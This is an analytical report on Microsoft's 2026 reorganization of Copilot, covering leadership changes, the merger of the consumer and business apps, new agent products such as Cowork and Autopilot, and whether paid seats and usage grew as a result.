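Despite his new title of Executive Vice President, Copilot, Andreou could not give orders to the people who ran the platform, Office or the models. Only Nadella could, and he seems to have wanted this arrangement. In October 2025 he had appointed a chief executive for Microsoft's commercial business to free more of his time for technical work, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft’s AI Reboot Reshapes Satya Nadella’s Leadership Team* (2026). By May 2026 he was reviewing AI metrics weekly and holding a separate weekly meeting with Copilot's leaders.

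Nadella was managing other parts of the company in the same way. Business Insider reports that he had quietly dissolved the senior leadership team, the executives who had run Microsoft's largest businesses. Smaller groups replaced it, along with an engineering group of about 35 people in which product leaders and engineers work with him more directly. He had been studying start-ups and had called Microsoft's size "a massive disadvantage" in AI. Start-up founders often run their company's main product, but Nadella was also running a company of 220,000 people, so he had to divide his attention between disputes about Copilot and everything else.

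The joint leadership of the platform and the apps was easier to excuse, because Jha had given himself until June to decide who would own which decisions, and Nadella may not have wanted to decide before he did. It would have been a poor permanent arrangement, since three people sharing two jobs can each reasonably believe that a problem belongs to someone else.

Suleyman's position was also unclear. He was giving up Copilot, and wrote that the new structure would let him put all his energy into superintelligence. But he also promised to stay "directly involved in much of the day-to-day operation of MAI", to keep attending its leadership meetings and to support Andreou on "all areas of product strategy". His continued involvement might have helped in the first months, since many of Andreou's staff had worked for Suleyman until the announcement. It could also have left them unsure which of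 the two had the final say.

Nadella and Suleyman did not say what would happen to Bing and Edge, which Suleyman had also been running, and did not mention GitHub Copilot in their memos. Davuluri had no seat on the leadership team, although Copilot is part of Windows. The "unified" Copilot therefore covered only the consumer and Microsoft 365 assistants, and other teams still ran Microsoft's other Copilots.

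### Whether Suleyman gained or lost

From the first day, accounts of Suleyman's move differed. Sophia described the restructuring as freeing him to focus on new models. GeekWire wrote that Microsoft was "narrowing" his role. Thurrott found it hard not to see the move as "a demotion of sorts", because Suleyman had previously led the consumer Copilot.

Suleyman told CNBC that he was "genuinely thrilled", because most of the future value in AI would come from the models. SAMexpert, which quotes the interview, sees the remark as a return to one of his long-standing themes. The remark alone is weak evidence, since an executive who had just lost a product would probably say the same. Nadella's statement that the two men had worked on the plan "for some time" has the same weakness.

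Suleyman's actions before March are more convincing. In April 2025, at Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary event, he said it was "absolutely mission-critical" for the company to eventually be able to build AI self-sufficiently. He set up the superintelligence team that November, and by early 2026 he had left most of the consumer product to Andreou. He also wrote that he had been working in the background with other leaders on a plan to merge the two Copilots. "We all know this makes sense," he told his staff. If that account is accurate, he helped plan the reorganization that ended his responsibility for Copilot.

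But Nadella had hired Suleyman in 2024 "to lead Copilot", and wrote then of building AI products "loved by end-users". Two years later Suleyman told employees that he had come to Microsoft "with an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". He may well have hoped for that from the beginning, but Nadella had not introduced him that way. Nadella would also have had less reason to change who ran the consumer Copilot if he had been happy with its progress.

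Thurrott suggests that Suleyman's human-centered view of AI may have been at odds with Nadella's more aggressive approach. The article gives no evidence for this, and Nadella's memo is evidence against it. In the memo, Nadella praised Suleyman for keeping "human control, agency, and economic opportunity" at the center of his work, and named this as one of his qualifications for leading it.

Later reports show how much smaller Suleyman's organization had become. In May, Business Insider saw an organizational chart in which he oversaw roughly 650 employees. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Andreou had 11,000 by late June. These numbers exaggerate the difference in importance, because training models depends less on staff size than on computing power, and Suleyman wrote that his long-term supply of it was "locked". Business Insider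 also describes him as still close to Nadella.

More telling, the same article lists only three members of the Copilot leadership team: Lamanna, Andreou and Roslansky. Suleyman had presented the team as the way to make sure that models and products developed together, so his absence two months later would be a real loss of influence. But the list may be incomplete. It also omits Clarke, and it may include only the people who attended the weekly meeting with Nadella.

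Suleyman lost control of Copilot, but he probably didn't fight to keep it. He gave up a large organization whose main product was doing badly, and he gained time and computing power for work he had already begun. How well this works out for him depends on his models, since Andreou and Lamanna can use OpenAI's or Anthropic's if his are not good enough.

### The May reshuffle

Jha's managers finished dividing up his organization in the first week of May, earlier than they had promised. Warren's account shows that the changes also settled most of what Nadella had left vague in March.

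Roslansky took on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and video meeting program, in addition to Office, and led both as the new Work Experiences Group. He had just handed over his other job, chief executive of LinkedIn, to Dan Shapero, its chief operating officer, according to Windows Report's *LinkedIn's Former CEO, Ryan Roslansky, Reportedly Now Heads Microsoft Teams*. Shapero still reported to him.

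Lamanna took over the platform, and his group was called Copilot, Agents, and Platform (CAP). It included BizChat (the chat part of the business Copilot) and Dynamics 365 (Microsoft's software for sales, finance and similar work). He also gained Microsoft 365 Core (the shared services that Clarke had run) and the teams behind OneDrive and SharePoint, where companies store their documents. Teper and Koenigsbauer, both Office veterans whom Microsoft had promoted in March, now reported to him.

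The document stores matter because the business Copilot depends on a company's files and the permissions attached to them. From May, the files, the permissions and the agents that use them were all in Lamanna's organization. This fits Nadella's principle, because a team that builds agents no longer needs another executive's help to change how those agents reach a document.

Clarke lost the organization he had led for nearly a decade and became chief technology officer of Application Systems. Jha wrote that Clarke would focus on the "overall systems architecture across M365 and Copilot" and on how it fits with the models, Microsoft's cloud and its chips. Clarke was therefore responsible for the design that was supposed to determine the company's boundaries, while the engineers who would build it worked for Lamanna and others. Lamanna thanked him for his "years of stewardship", which suggests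 that the handover was permanent.

Davuluri kept Windows and devices and gained a small team from Intentional Software, which Microsoft bought in 2017. Intentional's founder, Charles Simonyi, had overseen the creation of Word and Excel decades earlier.

That same week, Microsoft was preparing to offer voluntary retirement to American employees whose age and years of service added up to 70 or more, such as a 50-year-old with 20 years at the company. Warren expected many people in the Windows and Office organizations to qualify. Microsoft was therefore encouraging some of its most experienced Office employees to leave while it was changing who ran Office.

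### Roslansky's departure

The May structure lasted less than five months. On 1 October Microsoft announced that Roslansky would leave after nearly 18 years at LinkedIn and Microsoft, and would advise Nadella until the end of 2026. He said the next phase of the work required someone in Redmond, the company's headquarters near Seattle, "full time, every day". Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, reports that his family lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. His youngest daughter had just started high school, and he did not want to uproot the family.

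There is no strong reason to doubt this, although distance had not stopped Andreou from taking the Copilot job when he lived across from Microsoft's Silicon Valley campus. Roslansky had also expressed some unease about AI at work. About a month earlier he had called documents written entirely by AI "a doom loop" for workers, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Ryan Roslansky Is Leaving After Nearly 18 Years At LinkedIn and Microsoft* (2026). He warned of "an ocean of sameness". The criticism was pointed, coming from the head of Office a few weeks before Microsoft relaunched Copilot, but neither he nor Microsoft connected it with his leaving.

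Nadella divided Roslansky's organization between the two remaining leaders of the Copilot product rather than look for a new head of Office. Chauhan, who had run the Office product group since May, and Lan Ye, the president responsible for Teams, moved with their staff to Lamanna's group. Jon Friedman, the chief design officer of Microsoft 365, moved to Andreou's. Shapero continued to lead LinkedIn and began reporting directly to Nadella.

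Nadella again gave a product-based reason, describing Copilot as a new "OS for work", with Office "fully embedded in Copilot and vice versa". An operating system (OS) is the software through which a person reaches everything else on a computer, so the comparison implies that people will open Copilot first and get to Word or Excel from there. If that is the plan, it makes sense for one executive to run both the platform and the apps. But Nadella had kept them separate in March and combined them only when Roslansky left. His reasoning can explain the new arrangement, but he could have used it almost as easily to defend the old one.

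### Lamanna's rise

Lamanna gained more from the reorganization than anyone else, although the March headlines focused on Andreou and Suleyman. *The kingdom of Charles the L* (Niiranen, 2026) traces his career. Lamanna joined Microsoft straight from college, left to start MetricsHub, and came back in 2013 when Microsoft bought it. After about five years in the cloud business, he moved to business software. By 2018 he was running tools that let office workers build simple programs with little or no code. Analysts did not yet take such tools seriously. A colleague of Lamanna's later recalled that when they first described the idea to an analyst, the analyst laughed.

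Those tools proved useful preparation because they needed connections to hundreds of other programs and controls over what employees could do with them, and companies need the same things to use agents. Lamanna went on to run all of Microsoft's business applications. In June 2025 his group moved into Jha's organization, which put him alongside the Office and Microsoft 365 Copilot teams for the first time. That summer he persuaded Nadella to pay for Anthropic's models.

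Lamanna's later promotions came quickly. Microsoft named him an executive vice president in March 2026, gave him the platform and the document stores in May, and added Office and Teams in October. Two weeks later, The Information called him the "new Office chief" who had fixed Copilot. Parekh's summary of the article reports that people inside Microsoft were discussing Lamanna, then 38, as a possible successor to Nadella. Niiranen, who advises companies on Lamanna's older products and has followed his career closely and with plain admiration, also puts him on the shortlist. The succession talk is speculation, but the growth of his responsibilities is documented.

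### Who controls Copilot now

Andreou still leads the Copilot experience, and he and Lamanna both report to Nadella. Parekh therefore slightly overstates Lamanna's position in writing that he runs "Office and Copilot". Niiranen more accurately writes that Copilot's leadership "remains shared".

Lamanna's organization reportedly has about 25,000 people, compared with Andreou's 11,000. The 25,000 figure is less well documented, and the 11,000 dates from June, before Friedman and his designers joined. Still, Lamanna's group is very likely much larger, since it contains Office, Teams, Dynamics 365, SharePoint and the services that support them. If the 25,000 figure is right, he has nearly 40 times as many people as Suleyman had in May.

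Lamanna's larger staff gives him control of most of the engineering that Andreou's plans depend on, though not the authority to overrule anyone. If Andreou wants Copilot to open a spreadsheet in a new way, his designers and engineers can build the part the user sees, but Lamanna's teams have to change Excel and connect Copilot to the company's files. Lamanna needs Andreou much less, particularly for agents that work in the background and need little interface. Andreou has the advantage in the consumer product, which involves fewer company files and administrators, and in the look of the whole suite, because Friedman's move put Andreou in charge of design for the Office apps as well as Copilot.

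This arrangement is simpler than the one Nadella announced in March. Two executives now run the product, down from four, and each of the original areas has one leader. Lamanna leads the platform and the apps, Andreou leads the experience, and Suleyman leads the models. Nadella still decides when they disagree.

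## Merging the consumer and business versions of Copilot

Nadella merged the Copilot teams in March, but Microsoft did not start merging the apps until August. In the meantime, a Windows user could have two similar Copilot icons on the taskbar, one for the consumer assistant and one for the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps Into a Single User Experience* (2026) reports that Microsoft had found customers disliked switching between its growing number of Copilots. Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* argues that the split never made sense because people commonly want help with both work and personal matters.

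### One app, two accounts

The two versions could share screens and buttons fairly easily, but handling data was harder. The business Copilot can read an employer's emails and files, while the consumer version can connect to a person's own email, calendar and cloud storage. A single app has to handle work and personal data without mixing them.

Microsoft kept personal and work accounts separate inside the app. People can sign in to either or both and switch between them. According to Microsoft's support page, data does not pass from one account to the other, and according to GeekWire (2026), employers cannot see personal activity. This separation protects privacy but makes Copilot less unified than it looks. For example, if an employee asks her work Copilot to find time for a meeting, it can't check her personal calendar for a dentist's appointment.

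A color cue shows which account is in use, according to Herrera's *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (2026). The cue matters because the software can't stop people from putting data in the wrong place. Office Watch warns in *Two Copilot Apps Become One* that having both accounts in one app makes it much easier to paste company material into a personal chat by mistake.

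Microsoft told administrators that their security, privacy and compliance controls would not change, but they had to redo at least one setting for the new Copilot app. Recall, a Windows feature, regularly takes screenshots of what a person is doing so that AI can search them later. Companies can exclude particular apps, but an exclusion for the old Copilot app did not carry over to the new one. If an administrator missed this, Recall could have captured conversations the company had meant to exclude.

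The combined app was called Microsoft Copilot. It began rolling out on phones and the web in mid-August, and on Windows and Mac computers in mid-September. The merger left fewer apps to choose from, but the paid business licence was still called Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot also kept their names.

### What consumers lost

In early July, Andreou wrote in a memo to his staff about the coming app that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*. Copilot was to focus on "real work" and had to "earn the right to exist".

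Most of what Microsoft removed came from the consumer app. From 18 August it began retiring these features:

- Podcasts, which turned websites and documents into spoken discussions
- Group Chat
- Deep Research, which searched the web and wrote long reports
- Mico, the animated character that accompanied voice conversations

Group Chat and Mico were less than a year old. GeekWire counts Mico among Microsoft's abandoned characters and assistants, such as Clippy, the talking paperclip in Office 97. Mico may remain in some of Copilot's education features.

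Consumers who wanted to keep using a similar research tool, Researcher, had to pay for Microsoft 365 Premium, which costs more than Personal or Family. Free users could still chat, but Microsoft warned that some would reach their limits sooner.

Reports conflict on what happened to old group conversations. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* reported that the threads would not transfer, as did GeekWire and Windows Central. But according to Microsoft's support page, each group chat becomes a one-to-one conversation with Copilot, without the other participants' requests and images. The support page may be more recent, since GeekWire notes that Microsoft revised other details after the announcement.

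Business users saw little more than a new name and icon. Windows Central also found that the consumer app's new interface looked more like the business one. Microsoft had therefore come closer to moving consumers into the business app than to combining the two equally. The executive in charge had come from Snap, a consumer company, but businesses paid for most of Copilot.

### The retreat from Windows and Xbox

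Microsoft was also removing Copilot from places where people had not asked for it. On 20 March, three days after the reorganization, Pavan Davuluri published a post committing to improve the quality of Windows. Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) presents the post as background to Copilot's gradual removal from parts of the operating system.

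*Microsoft Resets Copilot Strategy*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that around the same time Microsoft paused the automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers outside the European Economic Area. Computers that already had the app kept it. The summary also reports that from 15 April most business users would need a paid licence to use the full Copilot Chat in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. Some people therefore saw less of Copilot because Microsoft wanted to charge for it, regardless of their complaints.

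Xbox went further and dropped its gaming chatbot, which Microsoft had presented in March 2025 as offering tips, coaching and reminders of where a player had left off. In May 2026 Asha Sharma, the new head of Xbox, ended it on phones and canceled its planned launch on consoles, GeekWire reported. Sharma said Xbox needed to "address friction for both players and developers". The Star's *Xbox is getting rid of its AI chatbot* (2026) describes customers' complaints as the apparent reason for the decision.

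Andreou posted about the removal, thanking Sharma for the partnership, and then deleted the post. Windows Latest speculates that Microsoft was embarrassed to admit defeat. The post suggests that Andreou supported the decision, even though it meant his product would appear in one fewer place.

Microsoft was still redesigning Copilot in the products where it planned to keep it. That spring, it gave the Copilot app and the Office programs a new layout based on "progressive disclosure", which HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Major Microsoft 365 Copilot Redesign To Streamline Office Workflows* describes as showing people only what they need, when they need it.

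### Andreou and Copilot Tasks

Andreou was senior vice president of product and growth at Snap until 2023. Microsoft employees told Herrera that Andreou was technically skilled and immersed himself in projects. Constantin says he writes code alongside the developers. Andreou makes short-term plans because, he says, "a six to twelve month roadmap doesn't really exist" when the technology is changing so quickly.

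Copilot Tasks, his team's consumer agent, is the best example of this approach. The cheeseburger order was a sensible test because an agent has to find the right restaurant and item, enter the address and complete the order, and a mistake at any step could make the order fail. A single success is little evidence of how reliable the agent is, but it showed Andreou that all the parts worked together.

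According to Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks*, the user describes what she wants, such as finding well-rated plumbers nearby, comparing their quotes and booking the best one. Copilot then makes a plan and carries it out in the background, using its own computer and browser in Microsoft's cloud. She can change the instructions, pause the job or cancel it. Copilot should ask before it spends money or sends a message for her, and it reports back when it finishes. Jobs can also repeat, such as a search for new apartments every Friday.

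An earlier feature, Copilot Actions, also operated websites, but it did so in front of the user, according to Windows Central. Working in the background lets the user do something else, but she won't see a mistake as it happens, so the request for consent becomes more important. In February, Microsoft used the line "It's not autopilot. It's a copilot" to promote the consent request.

### Copilot Cowork and agent mode

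Tasks was for individuals. On 9 March Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork for people at work, which it had developed with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an employee preparing to meet a customer. From one request, Cowork can put together a presentation, collect the financial figures, email the team and find time in the calendar to prepare.

To do this, Cowork has to find the right customer's figures, put them into the slides and check when the employee is free. Claude Cowork started from a folder on the user's computer, but Microsoft could offer its version to companies that already kept this information in Microsoft 365.

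In May 2026, Duke OIT told staff and students at Duke University that Cowork could also follow up on meetings and use "skills", which are reusable instructions for recurring work (*Cowork now available in Microsoft Copilot*). Microsoft later made Cowork available beyond the early testers (*Copilot Cowork is now generally available*). It required a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and cost extra depending on use.

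Agent mode is narrower than Cowork because it works inside an Office program. Microsoft first introduced it in Excel and Word in September 2025. If an employee asks for a sales forecast in Excel, Copilot plans the steps, adds the formulas and charts to the open workbook, checks the result and corrects any errors it finds. The employee can watch the spreadsheet change and edit it afterwards. Cowork is more useful when a job involves email, calendars and several documents.

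Agent mode was the default in Office by October 2026, according to Parekh. It makes models from OpenAI and Anthropic reason longer about a task. The change addressed the 2025 complaints about Excel and PowerPoint, and people can benefit from agent mode without knowing it exists.

### Autopilot

Unlike Tasks, Cowork and agent mode, which mostly start with a particular request, Autopilot starts with a continuing responsibility. The user gives the agent a name, a role and a goal, such as keeping a project on schedule. The agent can watch the team's channels, record decisions and deadlines, remind colleagues when something is due and collect material for the next meeting. It keeps working when the user is away. Colleagues can mention it in Teams or Outlook much as they would a person.

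Microsoft originally called the Autopilot agent Scout. It came out of experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, according to *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026). Scout ran on the user's own machine, according to *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* (Quickenden, 2026). Autopilot runs in the cloud, with its own memory, workspace and identity. The separate identity should help a company distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's.

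Microsoft's developers have also been learning from competitors. Omar Shahine, who leads Autopilot, talks with Charles Lamanna every day about rival agents such as Meta's Muse. Parekh notes that using outside tools is unusual at Microsoft, but that Shahine considers it necessary.

Seven months after promising that Tasks was "not autopilot", Microsoft named another agent Autopilot. The change went beyond branding. A person can approve one booking, but she can't approve everything an agent does overnight without losing most of the benefit, so a company has to decide in advance what the agent may open and do. Andreou said at the launch that the autonomy and flexibility that make such an agent good also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

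Microsoft's main answer is that Autopilot stays within the organization's permissions and boundaries (Millward, 2026, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*). This limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't prevent mistakes inside those limits. An agent allowed to email customers could still send one the wrong price.

### The September app

Fortune first reported in May that Microsoft was building a "super app" to bring its scattered Copilot tools together. Nadella promised the app at Microsoft's Build conference in June, and on 29 July he told investors it would be out by the end of September. OpenAI unveiled its own super app in July.

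Nadella, Andreou and Lamanna presented the app at Microsoft's headquarters on 23 September, and the company announced it publicly two days later. Annie Pearl, a corporate vice president of Copilot, told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, that Microsoft wanted it to become "an all-in-one productivity suite". It has three parts:

- **Home** combines ordinary chat with Cowork. It also contains full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*, so people can edit a document without leaving Copilot.
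- **Code** builds small programs from a description in plain language. It uses the same technology as GitHub Copilot, but Pearl said it was for people who aren't software engineers. A sales manager could ask for a dashboard of late orders, for instance.
- **Autopilot** contains the agent that runs continuously.

Home gives people one box for every request so that they don't have to choose among these tools. If a job looks too complicated for chat, Copilot may suggest passing it to Cowork, and hands it over if the user agrees. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, presents this as a way to match the effort to the task. Asking first also matters because Cowork costs extra.

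The agents in all three parts depend on finding the right information. Microsoft 365 customers add 90 billion emails and 10 billion files a week, according to Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at work. An agent can't read everything it has permission to open, so Microsoft uses a layer of software called Work IQ to select the material relevant to each request. Spataro writes that this produces accurate answers, but he gives no test results to support the claim.

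Nadella technically met his September deadline, but few customers could use the new parts at first. Microsoft released them in stages, starting with small private tests or Frontier, its early-access program. The table combines Millward's September report with Spataro's November update at Microsoft's Ignite conference. Managed Runtime is the service that hosts programs built with Copilot.

| Part | Status in late September 2026 | Status on 17 November 2026 |
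|---|---|---|
| Home | Due in Frontier within weeks | Generally available |
| Code | Due in Frontier by the end of the month | Due for general release within weeks |
| Autopilot | About to enter a private test | Starting to reach Frontier customers |
| Managed Runtime | Public preview | Generally available |

Autopilot's slower release makes sense because an unsupervised agent's mistakes could go unnoticed for longer. It also meant that Autopilot, the most ambitious part of the new Copilot, had reached very few people by late 2026.

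### How reviewers and customers responded

The first reactions were mostly to the plan. On the day of the announcement, Quickenden called it "far far more than a new brand", and the summary of Rubino (2026) in *The AI built for work* called it a "strategic reset". Herrera saw a return to basics after years of Microsoft trying to win both consumers and businesses. A free version remains, but the full range of features requires a subscription or a workplace licence.

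Other reviewers worried about the cost. Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) treated usage charges as a bigger story than the new features. A company can budget for a fixed number of licences, but how much work employees will give to agents is harder to predict. Microsoft did let administrators set spending policies and employees see how much of their allowance was left.

In *Copilot as a platform*, Niiranen (2026) questioned whether customers would want to move programs they had built with other tools, such as Lovable, onto Microsoft's service. This doubt is reasonable, because the employee who made a program may see no reason to move it if it works. The company's administrators, however, might prefer to have it inside their own Microsoft 365 system, where they can control who uses it.

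On 1 October, six days after the announcement, Nadella praised the "strong response from customers, partners, and the broader ecosystem". Most customers did not yet have the new features, so he can't have been describing much experience with them.

Firms that sell and install Microsoft's software offer more specific evidence, although they have an interest in Copilot's success. Peter Fidler of WCA Technologies told Millward that Copilot helped him make budgeting and planning spreadsheets that would otherwise take weeks. Chris Regan of B&R Business Solutions said most of his customers still stayed within the computing included in their licences. But he also said some employees he would never have expected to use agents were reaching their spending limits a week into the month and asking him to raise them.

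## Whether more people pay for and use Copilot since the reorganization

Microsoft's latest count, in July 2026, was over 30 million paid business Copilot seats, up from 15 million in January. Employees also seem to be using Copilot more, although Microsoft reports use almost entirely as growth rates. Consumer Copilot has not had a comparable recovery. Sales were already speeding up before Nadella merged the teams, so the reorganization probably explains little of the growth up to July.

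### Paid seats

On its 29 April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 20 million paid Copilot seats. On 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million. In the press, Herrera wrote in June that about 4.5 percent of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers paid for Copilot. In October, Parekh, summarizing The Information's reporting, put the number of corporate users at over 30 million.

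| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 15 million | Paid seats | 3.3% |
| 29 April | Over 20 million | Paid seats | 4.4% |
| 27 June | About 4.5% | Share of customers who pay | 4.5% |
| 29 July | Over 30 million | Paid seats | 6.7% |
| 15 October | Over 30 million | "Corporate users" | 6.7%, if these are seats |

The table contains only three separate measurements. The June figure is almost certainly April's count expressed as a share, since 4.5 percent of 450 million is 20.25 million. The "corporate users" figure is probably July's count of seats rather than a measure of use, because Parekh writes that it had more than doubled since the start of the year, which matches the growth in seats.

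The shares after January are slightly too high because Microsoft's base of business subscriptions was growing by about 6 percent a year. If that growth continued, the July share was closer to 6.5 percent. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, rounds it to 7 percent.

Microsoft gave no seat count on 28 October. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nadella declined to disclose one. Microsoft had added roughly 5 million seats between January and March and 10 million between April and June. Another 10 million would have brought the total to 40 million by the end of September, which Microsoft would presumably have been glad to announce. But Nadella had told investors in April that growth might not come from "pure seat coverage" as in the past, and that Microsoft was looking for intense users. The number of seats very likely still rose after June, but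 perhaps more slowly.

### Large customers

England's National Health Service is the best-known new customer. Nadella said in July that it was giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff, after a trial in which the assistant saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, or about 9 percent of an eight-hour day. He did not explain how the trial had measured the time saved.

Accenture, the consulting firm, had even more, with over 740,000 seats. Bayer, Johnson & Johnson, Mercedes and Roche each committed to at least 90,000 seats in the same quarter. In July Nadella also cited KPMG, which was extending Copilot to its 276,000 staff; HSBC, with 200,000 seats; and ten companies that had each bought 60,000 or more, including Boeing and Procter & Gamble. EY took a broader bundle that includes Copilot for 400,000 employees.

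Even if every seat in these large orders were new, the customers Nadella named would account for only about a fifth of the seats added in each quarter. That is good news for Microsoft, since it means most of the growth came from smaller or less prominent companies.

Volkswagen announced in October that it planned to deploy Copilot to more than 330,000 employees, which was too late for the July count. If Microsoft counts seats only when a contract starts, the July count also left out the part of the NHS rollout that was still under way.

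### How much people use it

In July Nadella said that the average user was having nearly twice as many conversations as a year earlier, and that weekly engagement was on a par with Outlook and Teams. He did not define engagement, so this could mean that people spent as long with Copilot as with their email, which would be remarkable, or only that a similar share of licensed users opened the program each week.

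Nadella also said in July that the time customers took to reach high usage had fallen from months to days. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80 percent of a customer's users being active in a month. This figure bears more directly on Citi's disputed estimate that companies used only 10 percent of their seats. But Nadella did not say how many customers reached high usage, and an employee who tries Copilot once in a month counts as active.

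In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella says that daily users rose nearly 50 percent in the three months to September and more than fivefold in a year. Daily use is a better measure than monthly use, and 50 percent in one quarter is fast, but who was counted is less clear. Wheatley takes the figure to mean users of the business assistant, but Nadella had just described Copilot as one product for businesses and consumers, and Microsoft began moving consumers into the combined app in August. If the count includes them, part of the rise could come from people who already used the old consumer app.

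Nadella also reported that the number of customers using credits under usage-based billing, which charges for an agent's work on top of the seat, grew by more than 75 percent in the quarter. This shows that some companies found agents worth paying extra for. But the growth started from a low base, since Microsoft had introduced this billing for Cowork only in July, when it spoke of "thousands" of paying customers. The figure also counts customers regardless of how much they spend, so a company with one user counts as much as Accenture.

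This measure will soon be harder to interpret because some customers will start using credits without having decided to. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default from 1 December for Copilot licences sold to small and midsize businesses. Hood expected office workers to take up the new pricing more slowly than programmers had.

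### What the revenue figures show

Revenue from businesses' Microsoft 365 cloud subscriptions, which includes Copilot seats, rose 17 percent in the July–September quarter, or 18 percent after an accounting adjustment, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Growth had been 14 percent in the previous quarter, but it would be a mistake to credit Copilot with the difference.

In between, Microsoft moved GitHub's cloud services and Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, from Azure to this line, starting in July, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*. Hood said that revenue beat expectations because of GitHub Copilot, and that sales of E3, a mid-priced Microsoft 365 bundle, and of stand-alone products had been weaker.

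The timing of the change makes it hard to measure the effect of the new seats. Foley reports that many customers were getting 20 to 40 percent off, which brings the $30 price down to between $18 and $24. Ten million seats sold in the spring would yield between $540 million and $900 million a quarter, depending on how many buyers paid full price. That is 2 to 4 percent of the roughly $24.5 billion the line brought in at the end of 2025, enough to be visible from July onward, but GitHub's revenue was also added in July.

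Hood said that Copilot's revenue growth had accelerated, but she was referring to the office, programming and security assistants together. At July's seat count, the office assistant would bring in $10.8 billion a year at full price, or $6.5 billion if every customer had the largest discount. Those amounts are about 3.3 and 2 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue of $331 billion.

### Consumer Copilot

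Microsoft has published much less about the free assistant. Nadella and Hood gave no number of consumer Copilot users in their prepared remarks on the three earnings calls since the reorganization. Microsoft's latest total, according to CIO Dive, was still the October 2025 figure of 150 million monthly users across all its Copilots, which includes people using Copilot at work.

The latest figures directly comparing the three are from February and March 2026, around the time of the reorganization, which is too early to show whether it helped. Herrera wrote in June that the free version still trailed far behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT's app had 73 times as many daily users as Copilot's in February, so consumer Copilot could have doubled or tripled its users since then and still be far behind.

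Revenue from Microsoft's consumer subscriptions is a poor measure of whether more people pay for Copilot, because much of its growth came from a price increase the year before. That growth slowed from 33 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 24 percent in the second and 17 percent in the third, as the increase dropped out of the comparison. The number of subscriptions grew by only 7 percent.

In April Nadella said Microsoft was working to "win back fans" in its consumer business, and named Windows, Xbox, Bing and Edge but not Copilot. In August Microsoft cut features from the consumer Copilot app. Both suggest that the company was no longer trying very hard to catch up with ChatGPT among consumers.

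### Did the reorganization cause the growth?

The case for the reorganization is that it removed obstacles to improving the product. Chad Morganlander, a portfolio manager at an investment firm that owns Microsoft shares, told Herrera that the company was "getting rid of multiple levels of bureaucracy" and focusing on the product and the user. Microsoft no longer had two teams designing rival assistants, and from May one executive controlled both the agents and the files they needed. At least some of these changes probably helped.

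The timing suggests that the reorganization didn't cause most of the new Copilot seats. Microsoft added seats between January and March at three and a half times the rate of a year earlier, its fastest growth since Copilot's launch, but that quarter ended only two weeks after the announcement. Large companies usually take months to test software and negotiate a contract, so that quarter's buyers had almost certainly decided before the reorganization. Many of those who signed between April and June had probably at least started the process by then.

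Customers had also seen little of the merged team's work. Microsoft released the combined app on phones in August and on Windows in September, after its last seat count. Cowork went on general sale in June, but Microsoft had announced it before the reorganization. Nadella said user satisfaction doubled in the nine months to June, but consumer and business Copilot were separate organizations for more than half of that time.

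**Better models** are an explanation that fits the dates more closely. Microsoft added both Anthropic's models and agent mode in September 2025, six months before the reorganization. Nadella credited the models with one important improvement, telling investors in April that agent mode in Excel had worked poorly at first and improved only "because the model showed up."

OpenAI's models improved too. Parekh reports that they had caught up with Anthropic's in the months before October, and that Lamanna had made agent mode rely on them more. Because of this timing, these changes are a better explanation for the increase in daily use over the summer than for the seats sold in the winter. Anthropic's models could have helped persuade companies to buy Copilot, and OpenAI's could have encouraged employees to come back to it.

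**Bundles and discounts** could have raised sales without any improvement in the product. In the spring Microsoft launched E7, which costs $99 per user per month and combines Copilot with security software and Agent 365. Within two months customers had bought "millions" of E7 seats. Microsoft has not said whether the 30 million includes them. If it does, E7 could account for at least a fifth of the seats added between April and June, and employers may have bought some of those seats only for the security software.

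But not every E7 seat is a new Copilot seat. Fiserv, which Nadella named in October as an E7 customer, was already on his January list of large Copilot buyers. The discounts had also begun before the reorganization, and Microsoft spent more on advertising Copilot in early 2026. The jump in July may have been exaggerated because software salespeople typically push hardest to close deals in the last quarter of the financial year, which for Microsoft is April to June.

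**Growth across the whole market** is the hardest explanation to rule out. Two Microsoft products that the March memos did not change offer a rough comparison. Revenue from Foundry, Microsoft's service for companies that build their own agents, more than tripled in the year to September. GitHub Copilot's enterprise subscribers nearly tripled in the year to April. The comparison is imperfect because programmers took to AI earlier than office workers, but business demand for AI was rising fast enough that Microsoft 365 Copilot would probably have grown without the reorganization.

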